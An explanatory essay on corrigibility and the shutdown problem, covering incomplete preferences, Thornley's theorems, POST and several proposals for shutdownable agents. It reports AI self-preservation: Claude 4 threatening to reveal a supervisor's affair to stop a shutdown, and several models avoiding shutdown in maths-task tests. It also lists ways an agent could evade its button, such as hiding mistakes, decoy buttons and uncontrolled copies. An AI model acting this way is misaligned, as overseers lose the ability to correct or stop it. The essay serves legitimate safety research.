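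Wentworth and Lorell claim that a similar contract is available whenever an agent prefers B to A but doesn't rank C against either. The agent randomly adds a preference for C over A, or for B over C, with probabilities that leave the chance of getting C unchanged. It can keep improving its preferences in this way until a utility function can represent them. They conclude that an agent maximises utility if its strategy isn't dominated.

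In the shutdown case, anchovy stands for outcomes in which someone presses the shutdown button, and mushroom and pepperoni stand for outcomes in which nobody does. Under the contract, the agent causes some shutdowns and prevents others, while the overall chance of shutdown stays the same. This wouldn't reassure its operators, because they want to decide for themselves when it shuts down.

The argument needs several assumptions, many of which Wentworth and Lorell state. The subagents must agree about how likely each offer is, or they may not find a contract that both like. They must be able to bind themselves to the contract. They also have to consider future offers when they sign it but ignore them when they trade. Otherwise they might accept mushroom in the hope of exchanging it for sausage later, and the value of each pizza would depend on the offers still to come. Wentworth and Lorell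 think the argument would mostly hold if the subagents used these changing values and committed to a policy rather than a fixed ranking, but don't work this out.

They suggest that an agent could combine short-sighted trading with far-sighted commitment if a designer, evolution or a training process chose its preferences in advance. This is a reasonable worry about training, but a weaker reason to expect an agent to complete its own preferences, because an agent that can't see the later offers doesn't know what it would gain by doing so.

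The most important assumption is the veto, which makes the agent keep what it has unless it prefers what someone offers. In a comment on his own post, discussed below, Sami Petersen says the argument fails at this rule and at the agent's short-sighted trading. An agent that foresees it can exchange mushroom for anchovy, and then anchovy for pepperoni, can accept the first exchange.

### Petersen's rule for plans

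Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, sets out a rule for such an agent, which he calls Dynamic Strong Maximality. It builds on strong maximality, Bradley's stricter version of maximality. Under Petersen's rule, an agent may follow a plan if:

- the plan is strongly maximal among those still available, and
- the agent had no better plan of this kind at an earlier point.

The second condition only narrows the choice among plans that are already acceptable, so it never requires the agent to act against its current preferences. In the collector's case, it has the same effect as the Caprice Rule.

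Petersen calls an agent opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. He proves several results about agents whose preferences are Suzumura consistent:

- If the agent knows what choices it will face, strong maximality alone prevents anyone from forcing it into a loss, even if it is myopic.
- If the agent also plans ahead with his rule, it can reach every outcome that was strongly maximal at the start and no others. This makes it opportunistic. A plan that it accepts now will remain acceptable, and it will never later accept one that it would reject now.
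- The same consistency holds under uncertainty if the agent's preferences between plans stay the same and the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
- If the agent combines the rule with backward induction, the restriction on probabilities is unnecessary. The result then covers cases in which someone predicts the agent's later choice and acts on the prediction.

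Gustafsson's forcing pump is consistent with the result about myopic agents. The pump works by making the collector pay to avoid a mistake she might make later, and a myopic collector wouldn't pay because she doesn't consider later mistakes.

Petersen also shows that backward induction with splitting and ordinary strong maximality isn't enough. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but doesn't rank A against C. It can take C now or continue to a choice between A and B. It would choose A over B, so backward induction reduces the problem to A against C, and the agent may take C. Yet it could have had B, which it prefers to C. Petersen's rule excludes C because it compares C with every plan available at the start, including continuing and taking B.

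His theorems therefore refute the claim that an agent must maximise utility to avoid dominated strategies. The computation may still be hard, because the agent has to compare whole plans and keep track of those it has passed up.

### When trammelling occurs

An agent might follow Petersen's rule and still lose its preference gaps in practice. Petersen defines trammelling as a reduction in the agent's set of permissible options through repeated choice. Whether this happens depends on what the agent knows about its future choices.

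Suppose first that the collector knows about both offers. She gives up the egg and later refuses to buy it back. Her refusal does not by itself show that she prefers the album, because at the start she could permissibly aim for either the free egg or the album, and paying the fee was already ruled out. Petersen and Eric Chen therefore argue that trammelling does not occur in such cases, or when the agent is uncertain about its future choices but has considered all the possibilities.

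They compare the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the water, we can predict that it will get there. Its choice at the start was still arbitrary, which is what we wanted.

The other cases involve choices the agent never considered. Suppose the collector thinks the only choice is between an egg and an album. She takes the album, and the dealer then surprises her with another offer.

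If he offers the free egg again, no new outcome has appeared, so she may take either item. Petersen proves more generally that, without new outcomes or chance events, the agent's choice stays as arbitrary as before.

If he offers her the egg for a one-dollar fee, she must refuse because she could have had it for free. She now reliably chooses the album over an egg that she doesn't rank against it, and Petersen counts this as trammelling. She behaves the same way as when she expected the offer, so whether her behaviour counts as trammelling depends on what she knew in advance.

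He limits how far trammelling can go by grouping outcomes so that the agent ranks every pair within a group and no pair across groups. Suppose an agent can have a short trajectory worth 5 or 8, or a long one worth 3 or 9, and doesn't rank short ones against long ones. However its choices unfold, it never has to favour the short trajectory worth 8 over the long one worth 9, or the reverse. In general, at least one outcome in each group is not trammelled.

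This result assumes transitive preferences, no chance events, and well-defined groups. The groups are well defined for the global gaps that Thornley wants between trajectories of different lengths, but they may not be for local gaps. For example, pistachio and plain mint might both be comparable to mint with raisins but not to each other.

Petersen acknowledges that his case for known choices rests on a conceptual argument rather than a theorem, though he thinks some of the formal results can support it. He also leaves out unforeseen choices that involve chance.

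### Permissible plans and actual behaviour

Replying to the post, Wentworth argued that Petersen had defined trammelling wrongly. As he understood the rule, the agent somehow picks one of the permissible plans when it is switched on, and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit that plan. On this reading, trammelling still happens, but all at the beginning, even if nobody knew in advance which plan the agent would pick.

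He illustrated this with the shutdown button. Suppose an agent can permissibly aim either for an outcome in which someone presses the button or for one in which nobody does. Safety depends on what the agent ends up doing, and if it picks the second outcome, it may then stop its operators from pressing the button.

Petersen agrees that having several permissible plans isn't enough to keep an agent shutdownable. He thinks it is still necessary, because an agent with only one permissible outcome would have a reason to make that outcome more likely. If outcomes with and without a button press are both permissible, the agent has no such reason. Thornley's proposal adds conditions meant to stop the agent from interfering with the button.

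He also denied that an agent's first choice shows what its preferences have become. An agent that takes B from a menu of A, A+ and B might take A+ the next time it is offered the same menu, so predicting that it will always take B would be a mistake.

Another commenter, who sided with Wentworth, argued that an agent following the rule can't do better because it already behaves like subagents that have made a deal. The pizza example supports this. If each subagent judges whole plans by its average utility, vetoing both exchanges is worse for each than the randomised contract, so Petersen's rule forbids it. Every plan the rule allows includes at least one of the exchanges with some probability. If anchovy stands for a button press, a planning agent with these preferences would therefore interfere with the button even without a contract.

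Petersen replied that the rule always leaves the agent more than one permissible option, which doesn't look like the result of subagents bargaining over shares. That is true, but the remaining options could still all involve interference. They do in the pizza example, although the exchanges there are also free, and an agent might behave differently if it had to give something up to interfere with the button.

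The discussion ended with a narrower disagreement. Wentworth wanted an agent that won't spend resources to get the button pressed or to keep it unpressed, but will spend them to improve the outcome in either case. He asked whether a capable agent that followed Petersen's rule could keep behaving this way. Petersen thought his results gave grounds for optimism, but he had not yet worked out how an agent would behave if it followed both his rule and Thornley's other conditions.

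Petersen's theorems show that the threat of exploitation doesn't force an agent to fill the gaps in its preferences. But Wentworth is right that a designer needs more than this to make the agent safe. An agent could avoid every dominated outcome, start with many permissible plans, and always pick one that keeps it running. The designer also has to control how the agent picks among its permissible plans and whether it will give up resources to influence the shutdown button.

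### Utility over whole histories

One might object that an agent following such a rule is maximising utility after all, but over whole histories, including the options it turned down, rather than over final outcomes. We can define a utility function that assigns 1 to a history if every choice in it follows the rule, and 0 otherwise. A collector who refuses to buy back her egg then maximises utility, because she gets 1 by refusing and 0 by paying.

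Thornley answers that we can redescribe any behaviour in this way. The academic who pays $60 to get back her original contract also maximises utility if we assign that history a utility of 1 and every other history a utility of 0. Since the redescription fits every possible agent, it doesn't predict that an agent will avoid money pumps, acquire resources or resist shutdown. We get such predictions only if we also say what the agent's utility depends on. For example, an agent whose utility depends only on the final contract and the money it has left would never pay the dean to end up with the contract it started with.

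Redescribing a gap in an agent's preferences as indifference can also fail to predict its next choice. Suppose an agent always picks A+ over A but doesn't rank B against either. From a menu of A, A+ and B, it may take A+ or B, which we could explain by saying that A+ and B are equally good for it. In Petersen's example, the agent next sees A+, B and B+, where B+ is an improved version of B. If A+ and B are equally good, B+ must be better than A+, and we should predict that the agent will take B+. But it may still take A+. A description that leaves A+ unranked against both B and B+ fits the agent's choices from both menus.

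We could repair the complete description by making each option's value depend on the menu and on what the agent had turned down. But we would have to know the agent's rule to assign those values, so we wouldn't learn anything new from the utility function about what the agent will do.

One participant in the discussion of Petersen's post accepted that gaps are useful for prediction but asked why a designer would build them in if a complete agent could produce the same behaviour. A designer could try to build the complete agent, but the agent's utility function would have to give the right values to options it had turned down. A simpler function that depended only on outcomes would not reproduce the gap. Whichever description the designer used, they would still have to check whether training had produced the intended behaviour.

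## Shutdown and agents with complete preferences

Giving an agent incomplete preferences is worth the trouble only if complete preferences would make it hard to control. The main argument for thinking they would is that an agent that ranks every pair of outcomes will usually prefer either to stay on or to shut down, and it may act on that preference.

### Shutdownable and corrigible agents

Nate Soares and colleagues posed the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). As the philosopher David Thorstad summarises their proposal in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a corrigible agent:

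- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) sets a weaker requirement. The agent must shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, must not try to prevent or cause a press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. The competence requirement makes the problem hard, since an agent that does nothing is easy to switch off. It matters because developers who can't build an agent that is both useful and shutdownable may settle for one that is only useful.

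Most goals give an agent some reason to avoid shutdown. In Stuart Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Thorstad replies that an agent may have several goals. Avoiding shutdown may help it fetch the coffee but conflict with another goal, such as respecting what people want, and we can't tell from the slogan which goal the agent will put first. Thornley's theorems are more precise because they start from conditions on the agent's preferences as a whole.

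### Thornley's three theorems

Suppose an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. It thinks the chance of a press is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. Its action affects only this chance, not what is likely to happen if the button is pressed or if it isn't.

Thornley's First Theorem is that if the agent prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, it will reliably try to prevent a press. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to cause one. The theorem has six conditions:

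- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose at the next step and uses this to work out which lottery each action gives it now.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it tried to influence the button.
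- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: the agent doesn't mind moving probability between prospects if it is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: the agent's weak preferences are transitive.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

By Backward Induction, the agent treats its three actions as lotteries with a 50%, 90% or 10% chance of staying on. The two indifference conditions ensure that it doesn't care how these chances arise. If it prefers to stay on, Better Chances and Transitivity imply that it prefers the lottery with the 90% chance, so it tries to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed.

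The First Theorem, which doesn't assume completeness, implies that an agent has no reason to interfere if it has no preference between staying on and shutting down. The Second Theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and it limits how often an agent with complete preferences can lack that preference. If such an agent has no preference between two lotteries, it prefers any improved version of either lottery to the other, and prefers the other to any worsened version.

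An agent with complete preferences can lack a preference between two options only by being indifferent between them. For example, an agent that collects facts might be indifferent between finding three facts before an early shutdown and finding four before a late one. If a fifth fact becomes available on the late trajectory, the agent prefers that trajectory and has a reason to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed early. If the extra fact is on the early trajectory instead, the agent has a reason to cause an early press.

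Thornley shows that such an agent can rarely be indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one. Suppose it can find zero to five facts on a trajectory of either length, and always prefers more facts when the length is the same. A short trajectory can then be paired with a long one in 36 ways. Each short trajectory can tie with at most one long one, so the agent is indifferent in at most six pairs and has a preference in at least 30. A real agent's preferences would be less tidy, but an agent that rarely cared how many facts it found would not be very useful.

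Interfering with the button takes time and energy, perhaps too much to be worthwhile. The Third Theorem is about an agent's willingness to spend them. It keeps the three conditions of the Second Theorem and adds Pareto Indifference, the condition that the agent is indifferent between trajectories with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown. It also assumes that the agent is somewhat patient, meaning that it will sometimes accept less now for more later.

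| Trajectory | Facts at step 1 | Facts at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5 | 5 |
| Patient | 4 | 8 |
| Hasty | 6 | 1 |
| Shutdown | 5 | none, because the agent is off |

Suppose the agent prefers Patient to Steady, and Steady to Hasty. If Steady is at least as good as Shutdown, then by transitivity the agent prefers Patient to Shutdown, so it would give up a fact at step 1 to avoid being off at step 2. If Shutdown is at least as good as Steady, the agent prefers Shutdown to Hasty, so it would give up a fact at step 1 to be off at step 2. Completeness guarantees that at least one of these conditions holds. An agent with a large enough gap in its preferences between running and shutting down could avoid both.

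The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to prevent shutdown. Suppose it would rather find 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1, and is indifferent between shutting down at once and running for one more step without finding anything. It would then give up all 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at step 2. Thornley takes this as a sign that the agent would also spend the time and energy needed to find those 50 facts on protecting itself instead.

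### Looking for a condition to give up

To be sure that an agent won't interfere with its button, we have to be sure that it violates at least one of these conditions. For each condition, Thornley asks whether a useful agent could violate it and whether violating it would help. He finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes.

An agent that violated Backward Induction wouldn't think even one step ahead, and Better Chances seems necessary for acting sensibly under uncertainty. Some useful agents might violate Transitivity, but it is hard to see how this would make them easier to shut down. Developers could make an agent impatient by rewarding it more for early results. But less patience makes it less useful, and even a slightly patient agent will give up something to influence the shutdown button. This approach works only if interfering always requires the agent to give up more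 than it is willing to.

The most natural idea is to train the agent to dislike tampering with the button, which would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. The first of Thornley's two worries about this is that the aversion may be too narrow. If developers penalise an agent for blocking people's way to the button until it stops, it could still hide behaviour that people would object to, talk them out of pressing the button, make threats, build a decoy button or create copies of itself that ignore the real button. Developers could train against each of these, but they couldn't tell whether the agent had learned a general aversion or a list of forbidden methods.

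The second worry is that the aversion may be strong enough to restrain the agent in training but too weak to restrain it when it later finds a much bigger opportunity to achieve its goals. The Third Theorem suggests that a patient agent may make large sacrifices to influence the button, and acting against an aversion could be one of them.

That leaves Completeness, which Thornley gives up in his own proposal, POST, by removing preferences between trajectories of different lengths. (Thorstad objects that this makes agents perform worse.)

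### What a request changes

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proofs, but he asks whether they support the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe because we couldn't switch it off. That claim depends on how an agent behaves when its actions would lead to such a catastrophe and someone has asked it to stop. He doesn't require the agent to avoid causing its own shutdown, which might be a good thing in those circumstances.

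Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that finds something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when its owner says so. The First Theorem concerns an agent's preferences when nobody has made a request, and he thinks a request can change the agent's choice in two ways.

First, an urgent request to stop changes what the agent believes, because it is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10, a disaster at −100 and shutdown at 0. If it thinks there is a 1% chance of disaster, continuing has an expected value of 8.9, so it prefers to stay on. If the request raises the chance of disaster to 20%, continuing has an expected value of −12, so it prefers to shut down.

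Second, the request becomes part of the agent's history. An agent that respects human wishes may not care whether it touched a button nobody had mentioned, but it will care whether it prevented its own shutdown after being told to stop. After the request, such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the First Theorem no longer applies to it.

Both points depend on what the agent cares about. If the agent in the example put no value on avoiding the disaster, it would learn from the request only that someone was about to press the button, and it would still prefer to stay on. Thorstad accepts this but says that anyone who expects agents to be so indifferent to human interests has to argue for it. Thornley argues that it will be hard to make agents that always do what we want, because human preferences are complicated and even engineers have little idea what goes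 on inside systems trained by deep learning. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of always doing what we want and still be unwilling to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

I think Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show that catastrophe is likely, because they leave open which preferences agents will have.

But Thornley wants a way to be sure that an agent won't interfere, and an agent's presumed respect for human wishes doesn't provide one. That respect could be too narrow or too weak, just as a trained aversion to tampering could be. Thorstad's argument also works best for requests that humans have already made. An agent that wants to stay on could hide its mistakes so that nobody requests a shutdown.

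### Shutdown tests on language models

Experiments provide some direct evidence. In one, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails that revealed that a supervisor was planning to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they added that this instruction took priority over every other. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining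 that they could comply by asking for the next problem.

Much of the resistance therefore seems to come from unclear or conflicting instructions. The models had a task to finish and, at first, no reason to think that the shutdown mattered more. The maths test also involved no serious harm, so it is weak evidence about whether a model would resist shutdown in a catastrophe.

### Compensating an agent for shutdown

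Some researchers have tried to make agents shutdownable without giving up complete preferences. One proposal, utility indifference, goes back to Stuart Armstrong. The designer adds a correction to the agent's utility function so that the agent always expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the shutdown button.

Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 if it continues and 2 if it shuts down. The designer adds 8 to its utility if the shutdown button is pressed. If a new opportunity raises the value of continuing to 11, the correction rises to 9, so the agent is still indifferent between continuing and shutting down. Thornley points out that such agents violate Option Set Independence, because how good shutdown is for them depends on what else they could have done.

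In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) describes problems that Soares and colleagues found with this proposal. The correction depends on what the agent believes, so the agent has a reason to deceive itself. If it could convince itself that continuing would be worth 100, it would receive a correction of 98 when someone pressed the button. The proposal also doesn't stop the agent from creating other agents that resist shutdown. Finally, a corrigible agent would repair its button if it broke, but this agent has no reason to, because it loses nothing when the button is broken.

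### An agent that wants to shut down

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson go further in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2025) by proposing to give an agent shutdown as its only final goal. Developers would get useful work from it by ensuring that completing a task is its easiest way to reach shutdown. If it became able to escape their control, it would probably use its new abilities to switch itself off, which would also warn the developers about them.

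The drawback follows from the First Theorem, since an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one. If threatening people would get the button pressed sooner than doing the task, the agent has a reason to threaten them. Soares and colleagues raised this problem in 2015, and Goldstein and Robinson argue that developers can overcome it. The design drops Thornley's requirement that the agent leave the button alone, so its safety depends on whether the agent's attempts to cause a press are harmless.

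### The off-switch game

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different approach, in which the agent's uncertainty gives it a reason to accept shutdown. In their off-switch game, a robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a person who can let it act or switch it off. The robot aims only to maximise the person's utility, but it doesn't know what that utility is.

Suppose the robot thinks its action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to her, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting at once has an average value of 2. If the robot defers and she knows what she wants, she lets it act when the action is worth 10 and switches it off when the action is worth −6. Deferring has an average value of 5, so the robot leaves the decision to her.

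The First Theorem doesn't cover this game because the theorem assumes that preventing a press doesn't change what is likely to happen if the robot stays on. Here the person presses the switch only when the action is bad, so a robot that disabled the switch would make a bad outcome more likely.

But if the person decides wrongly 40% of the time, deferring is worth only 1.8 on average, and the robot does better by acting at once. A robot that is certain the action is worth 10 has a reason not to ask her if there is any chance she will make a mistake.

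In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove a general version of these results. If the person never makes mistakes, deferring is always at least as good for the robot as its other options. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot defers only if it is uncertain about her utility, and not always then. They also simulated 1,000 cases in which a robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

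Sven Neth argues in *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025) that even an uncertain robot might not defer, because it might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. Deferring gives the robot free information before it acts. An agent that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs in the standard Bayesian way never expects to lose by waiting for free information. An agent that uses a set of probabilities instead of a single one, or that violates Independence, may prefer to act without it.

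Benavoli and colleagues respond to several criticisms of this kind. They argue that a robot can use precise Bayesian methods to learn about a person whose own preferences are imprecise, and that approximate methods are still better than ignoring uncertainty. But they accept that it is an open question how an agent should keep updating its beliefs over time, and that the guarantee can fail if the robot and the person have different beliefs about the world.

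Hudson raises a more basic problem, which is that the robot must already be trying to maximise human utility. Developers who knew how to build such a robot would have solved much of the alignment problem.

### Rewarding an agent for accepting changes

Hudson's corrigibility transformation is meant to work for almost any goal. It treats shutdown as a special case of changing an agent's goal, and begins by letting the agent reject any such change without penalty.

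Suppose a task is worth 10 to an agent, but a person will ask it to stop before it finishes. The agent can unplug the off-switch at a loss of 2. It also chooses whether to accept or reject a request to stop.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, reject the request | 10 | 10 |
| Unplug the switch, reject any request | 8 | 8 |
| Unplug the switch, accept any request | 8 | 8.1 |
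| Do the task, accept the request | 0 | 10.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent does the task and rejects the request. It has no reason to give up reward to unplug the switch when it can reject requests without losing any. Hudson then changes the reward so that, for each action, the agent receives the long-run value the action would have under the original goal if the agent rejected the request, whether or not it does. The agent also gets a small bonus, here 0.1, for accepting. The best choice is now to do the task and stop when asked.

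The transformed agent cares only about its immediate reward, so it has no reason to protect its future. But that reward includes the long-run value of each action, so the agent can still pursue distant goals. This is how Hudson avoids the trade-off between patience and shutdownability in Thornley's Third Theorem.

He proves that the new goal is corrigible and doesn't reduce performance until someone requests a change. The proof assumes that the original goal assigns no intrinsic value to avoiding changes, and that the rest of the world behaves the same way whichever goal the agent has. An extended version also covers agents that the first agent creates. It penalises creating incorrigible agents and lets the first agent reject changes to its successors without penalty.

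Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds, simple simulated environments where an agent moves between squares. In the first, the agent could disable both legitimate and illegitimate shutdown signals on its way to a target. The transformed agent usually disabled only the illegitimate ones, and agents trained by other methods almost never did this. In the second, picking certain unripe fruit led to a change of goal. The transformed agent came closest to the intended behaviour, although an agent with a large reward for accepting changes also did well.

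Nobody has yet shown that the method works for large language models. Developers would have to give the agent a real ability to refuse shutdown and then rely on training to ensure it never does. The method also doesn't discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown in ways that require no sacrifice, so developers have to make sure that interfering with legitimate signals always requires one. A corrigible agent may also do permanent damage before anyone asks it to stop.

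### An assistant for someone with conflicting values

The off-switch game gives the person a single utility function. Benavoli and colleagues argue that this can undermine the robot's reason to defer, because people often have several values that they can't combine on one scale.

In their version of the game, the person first sends the robot a set of her choices. The robot uses them to estimate what she values and recommends an alternative to her current plan. It can carry out the alternative at once, keep the current plan, or defer to her. If it defers, she either allows the alternative or switches the robot off, which leaves her with the current plan.

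Suppose she runs customer service for a shop and cares about both customer satisfaction and saving money. A refund scores 8 for satisfaction and 2 for savings, while refusing one scores 3 and 7. If she gives the two values equal weight, the options tie at 5. She chooses the refund if she gives satisfaction slightly more weight, and refuses it if she gives savings slightly more.

When someone forces her to choose, she may weigh the two values a little differently each time and reverse her choice. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will interpret these reversals as mistakes. If it is also certain about what she values, it will conclude that she is too unreliable to decide, and it won't defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues think RLHF has this flaw, because annotators generally can't say that two responses are incomparable.

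Benavoli and colleagues' solution is to let the human say that two options are incomparable. In effect, the robot then uses a set of utility functions, one for each of her values. They prove that if she chooses without mistakes, no other action is better than deferring to her. If she makes mistakes, a robot that is certain about her values again has a better option than deferring. A robot that is uncertain about them may or may not have one, depending on the case.

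This result shows that the safe action is permissible, but, as with Petersen's rule for plans, that doesn't guarantee that the agent will take it. Suppose the robot knows that she can't compare getting a refund with refusing one, and that she currently plans to refuse. If the robot defers, she keeps to her plan. If it acts at once, she gets the refund. Neither outcome is better than the other, so maximality permits the robot to do either.

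### Putting shutdown before everything else

Benavoli and colleagues argue for non-Archimedean utilities in response to the shutdown problem. They want an agent for which no amount of success at its task can outweigh an instruction to shut down. A utility scale is Archimedean if enough small gains can always add up to more than any large one.

In this version of the game, every action includes both a task and a decision about whether to shut down. The agent must never block a shutdown when the person wants one, and never cause one when she doesn't. Its preferences about tasks must also be independent of its preferences about shutdown. This last requirement implies that the agent's utility is the sum of a value for the shutdown decision and a value for the task. It follows that the agent can meet the other two requirements only if the value of shutting down depends on what the person has asked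 for.

The agent therefore gets a bonus for following her instruction, and the difficulty is how large to make it. If a task is worth at most 10, a bonus of 15 is enough to make the agent obey. But three tasks may be worth 30 in total, so an agent that could finish all three by ignoring the instruction would do so. No finite bonus is enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make the agent useless, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5, so the agent could no longer tell a good task from a bad one.

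Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexicographic utility, which works like alphabetical order. The agent first compares two actions by whether they follow the shutdown instruction, and compares their tasks only if they tie on that. This violates continuity, as would refusing to accept any risk of death, however small, for $10.

Benavoli and colleagues connect this ranking with the tests on language models, in which most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Developers normally intend the system prompt to take priority. A lexicographic agent would always give it priority, but they leave how to build one to future work. They doubt that an agent could easily learn such a ranking from examples, so they suggest building in the top level and training only the preferences about tasks.

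The lexicographic ranking they use for shutdown is complete. Their argument for incompleteness therefore concerns how a robot should represent a person's values, and doesn't show that an agent's own preferences must be incomplete for it to be shutdownable.

Strict priority also causes trouble when the agent is uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a shutdown instruction is easier to handle, since it is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as when a pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot. But an agent that put the probability of obeying above everything else might still abandon its task to raise that probability slightly.

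Their model also takes the person's instruction as given. An agent that always obeys could still try to influence which instruction it receives, for example by hiding a problem that would lead the person to shut it down. Thornley's requirement that an agent not try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button rules this out, but the lexicographic ranking alone does not.

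## Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

To solve the shutdown problem, Thornley proposes that developers train agents to satisfy a condition he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

A trajectory's length is the number of steps before shutdown. Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips. If it runs for one step, it prefers making five paperclips to making four. But it has no preference between making four in one step and making 500 in two.

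POST doesn't specify what the agent prefers among trajectories of the same length, so an agent can satisfy it even if developers gave it the wrong goal. This is partly why Thornley thinks POST will be easier to train than full alignment with human preferences or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. In practice, he only has to exclude goals that make the agent value resisting shutdown for its own sake.

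### From trajectories to lotteries

An agent rarely knows when it will be shut down, so it has to choose between lotteries over trajectories. Thornley classifies pairs of lotteries by the trajectory-lengths that have some chance of occurring.

| Pair | Possible lengths | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same-length | identical | 60% length 1 and 40% length 2, against 90% length 1 and 10% length 2 |
| Part-shared-length | some in common | 60% length 1 and 40% length 2, against length 1 for certain |
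| Different-length | none in common | 60% length 1 and 40% length 2, against 20% length 3 and 80% length 4 |

He wants agents to have preferences only between same-length lotteries. Developers can train these preferences directly, with the method they use for POST. They also follow from POST and three conditions that he expects competent agents to satisfy anyway.

Negative Dominance deals with lotteries that have no trajectory lengths in common. POST leaves every trajectory in one lottery unranked against every trajectory in the other, so by Negative Dominance the agent has no preference between the two.

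The other two conditions deal with part-shared-length lotteries. Suppose an agent wants to earn money for its user, and the world is in one of three equally likely states. Each cell in the table gives the amount the agent earns and whether its trajectory is short or long.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
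| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

A is better than B in the first two states and unranked against it in the third. B has the same advantage over C, C over D, D over E, E over F, and F over A. An agent that always preferred the option with this advantage, as we might expect, would have cyclic preferences, which the Acyclicity condition forbids.

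The remaining condition, Non-Arbitrariness, stops the agent from applying the reasoning selectively. It requires that if the agent has any preference between part-shared-length lotteries, there is some probability short of certainty such that the agent prefers any option that is better with at least that probability and never worse. The table rules out two-thirds as that probability, and similar tables with more states rule out higher ones. The agent therefore has no preference between part-shared-length lotteries.

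Non-Arbitrariness is the least obvious of the three, since an agent could have a patchwork of preferences that fits no threshold. But developers don't need Non-Arbitrariness if they train agents directly to satisfy the result.

Thornley argues that an agent that picks at random between different lengths need not pick at random between resisting and allowing shutdown, because a competent agent in the real world always chooses between same-length lotteries. For example, resisting might give a 1% chance of early shutdown and a 99% chance of late shutdown, and allowing might reverse these figures, so both lengths are possible either way.

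Suppose instead that an agent gave some trajectory length a probability of zero after one of its actions. If it updated its beliefs in the standard Bayesian way, no later evidence could raise that probability. It might even accept a bet that would make it lose everything if that length occurred and gain nothing otherwise. Thornley concludes that such an agent would not be competent.

### Why a neutral agent leaves its button alone

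The next condition concerns paying to change the odds. Suppose an ice-cream shop gives a customer a free scoop and spins a wheel to choose the flavour. She has no preference between any of the flavours. The seller offers to bias the wheel towards a flavour of her choice if she pays a dollar. She would surely refuse, whether or not her preferences are complete.

Thornley calls this condition If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. To state it exactly, we write two lotteries as mixtures, with every probability above 0 and below 1:

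X = p₁X₁ + p₂X₂ + … + pₙXₙ

Y = q₁Y₁ + q₂Y₂ + … + qₙYₙ

Suppose the agent has no preference between any of the X parts, ranks each X part at least as high as the matching Y part, and ranks at least one X part higher. Then it prefers X to Y, whatever the probabilities are.

Thornley gives two further reasons to expect that competent agents won't pay to shift probability between options they have no preference between. If the customer would happily spin the wheel when she could have chosen a flavour herself, it would be strange for her to pay to bias it on a day when she has to spin. Training should also discourage such payments. Suppose a coffee-fetching agent picks at random when it can choose between two identical cups. If a barista is instead about to hand it one at random, bribing him to hand over the right-hand cup wastes the user's money, so developers will train the agent not to do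 it.

We can now divide each lottery by trajectory-length, so that X₁ is what X offers given the shortest possible length, X₂ is what it offers given the next shortest, and so on. The agent has no preference between these parts because they differ in length. The condition against costly shifts therefore implies what Thornley calls Neutrality:

Suppose two options, X and Y, have the same possible trajectory lengths. If the agent ranks X at least as high as Y given each length, and higher given at least one, it reliably chooses X.

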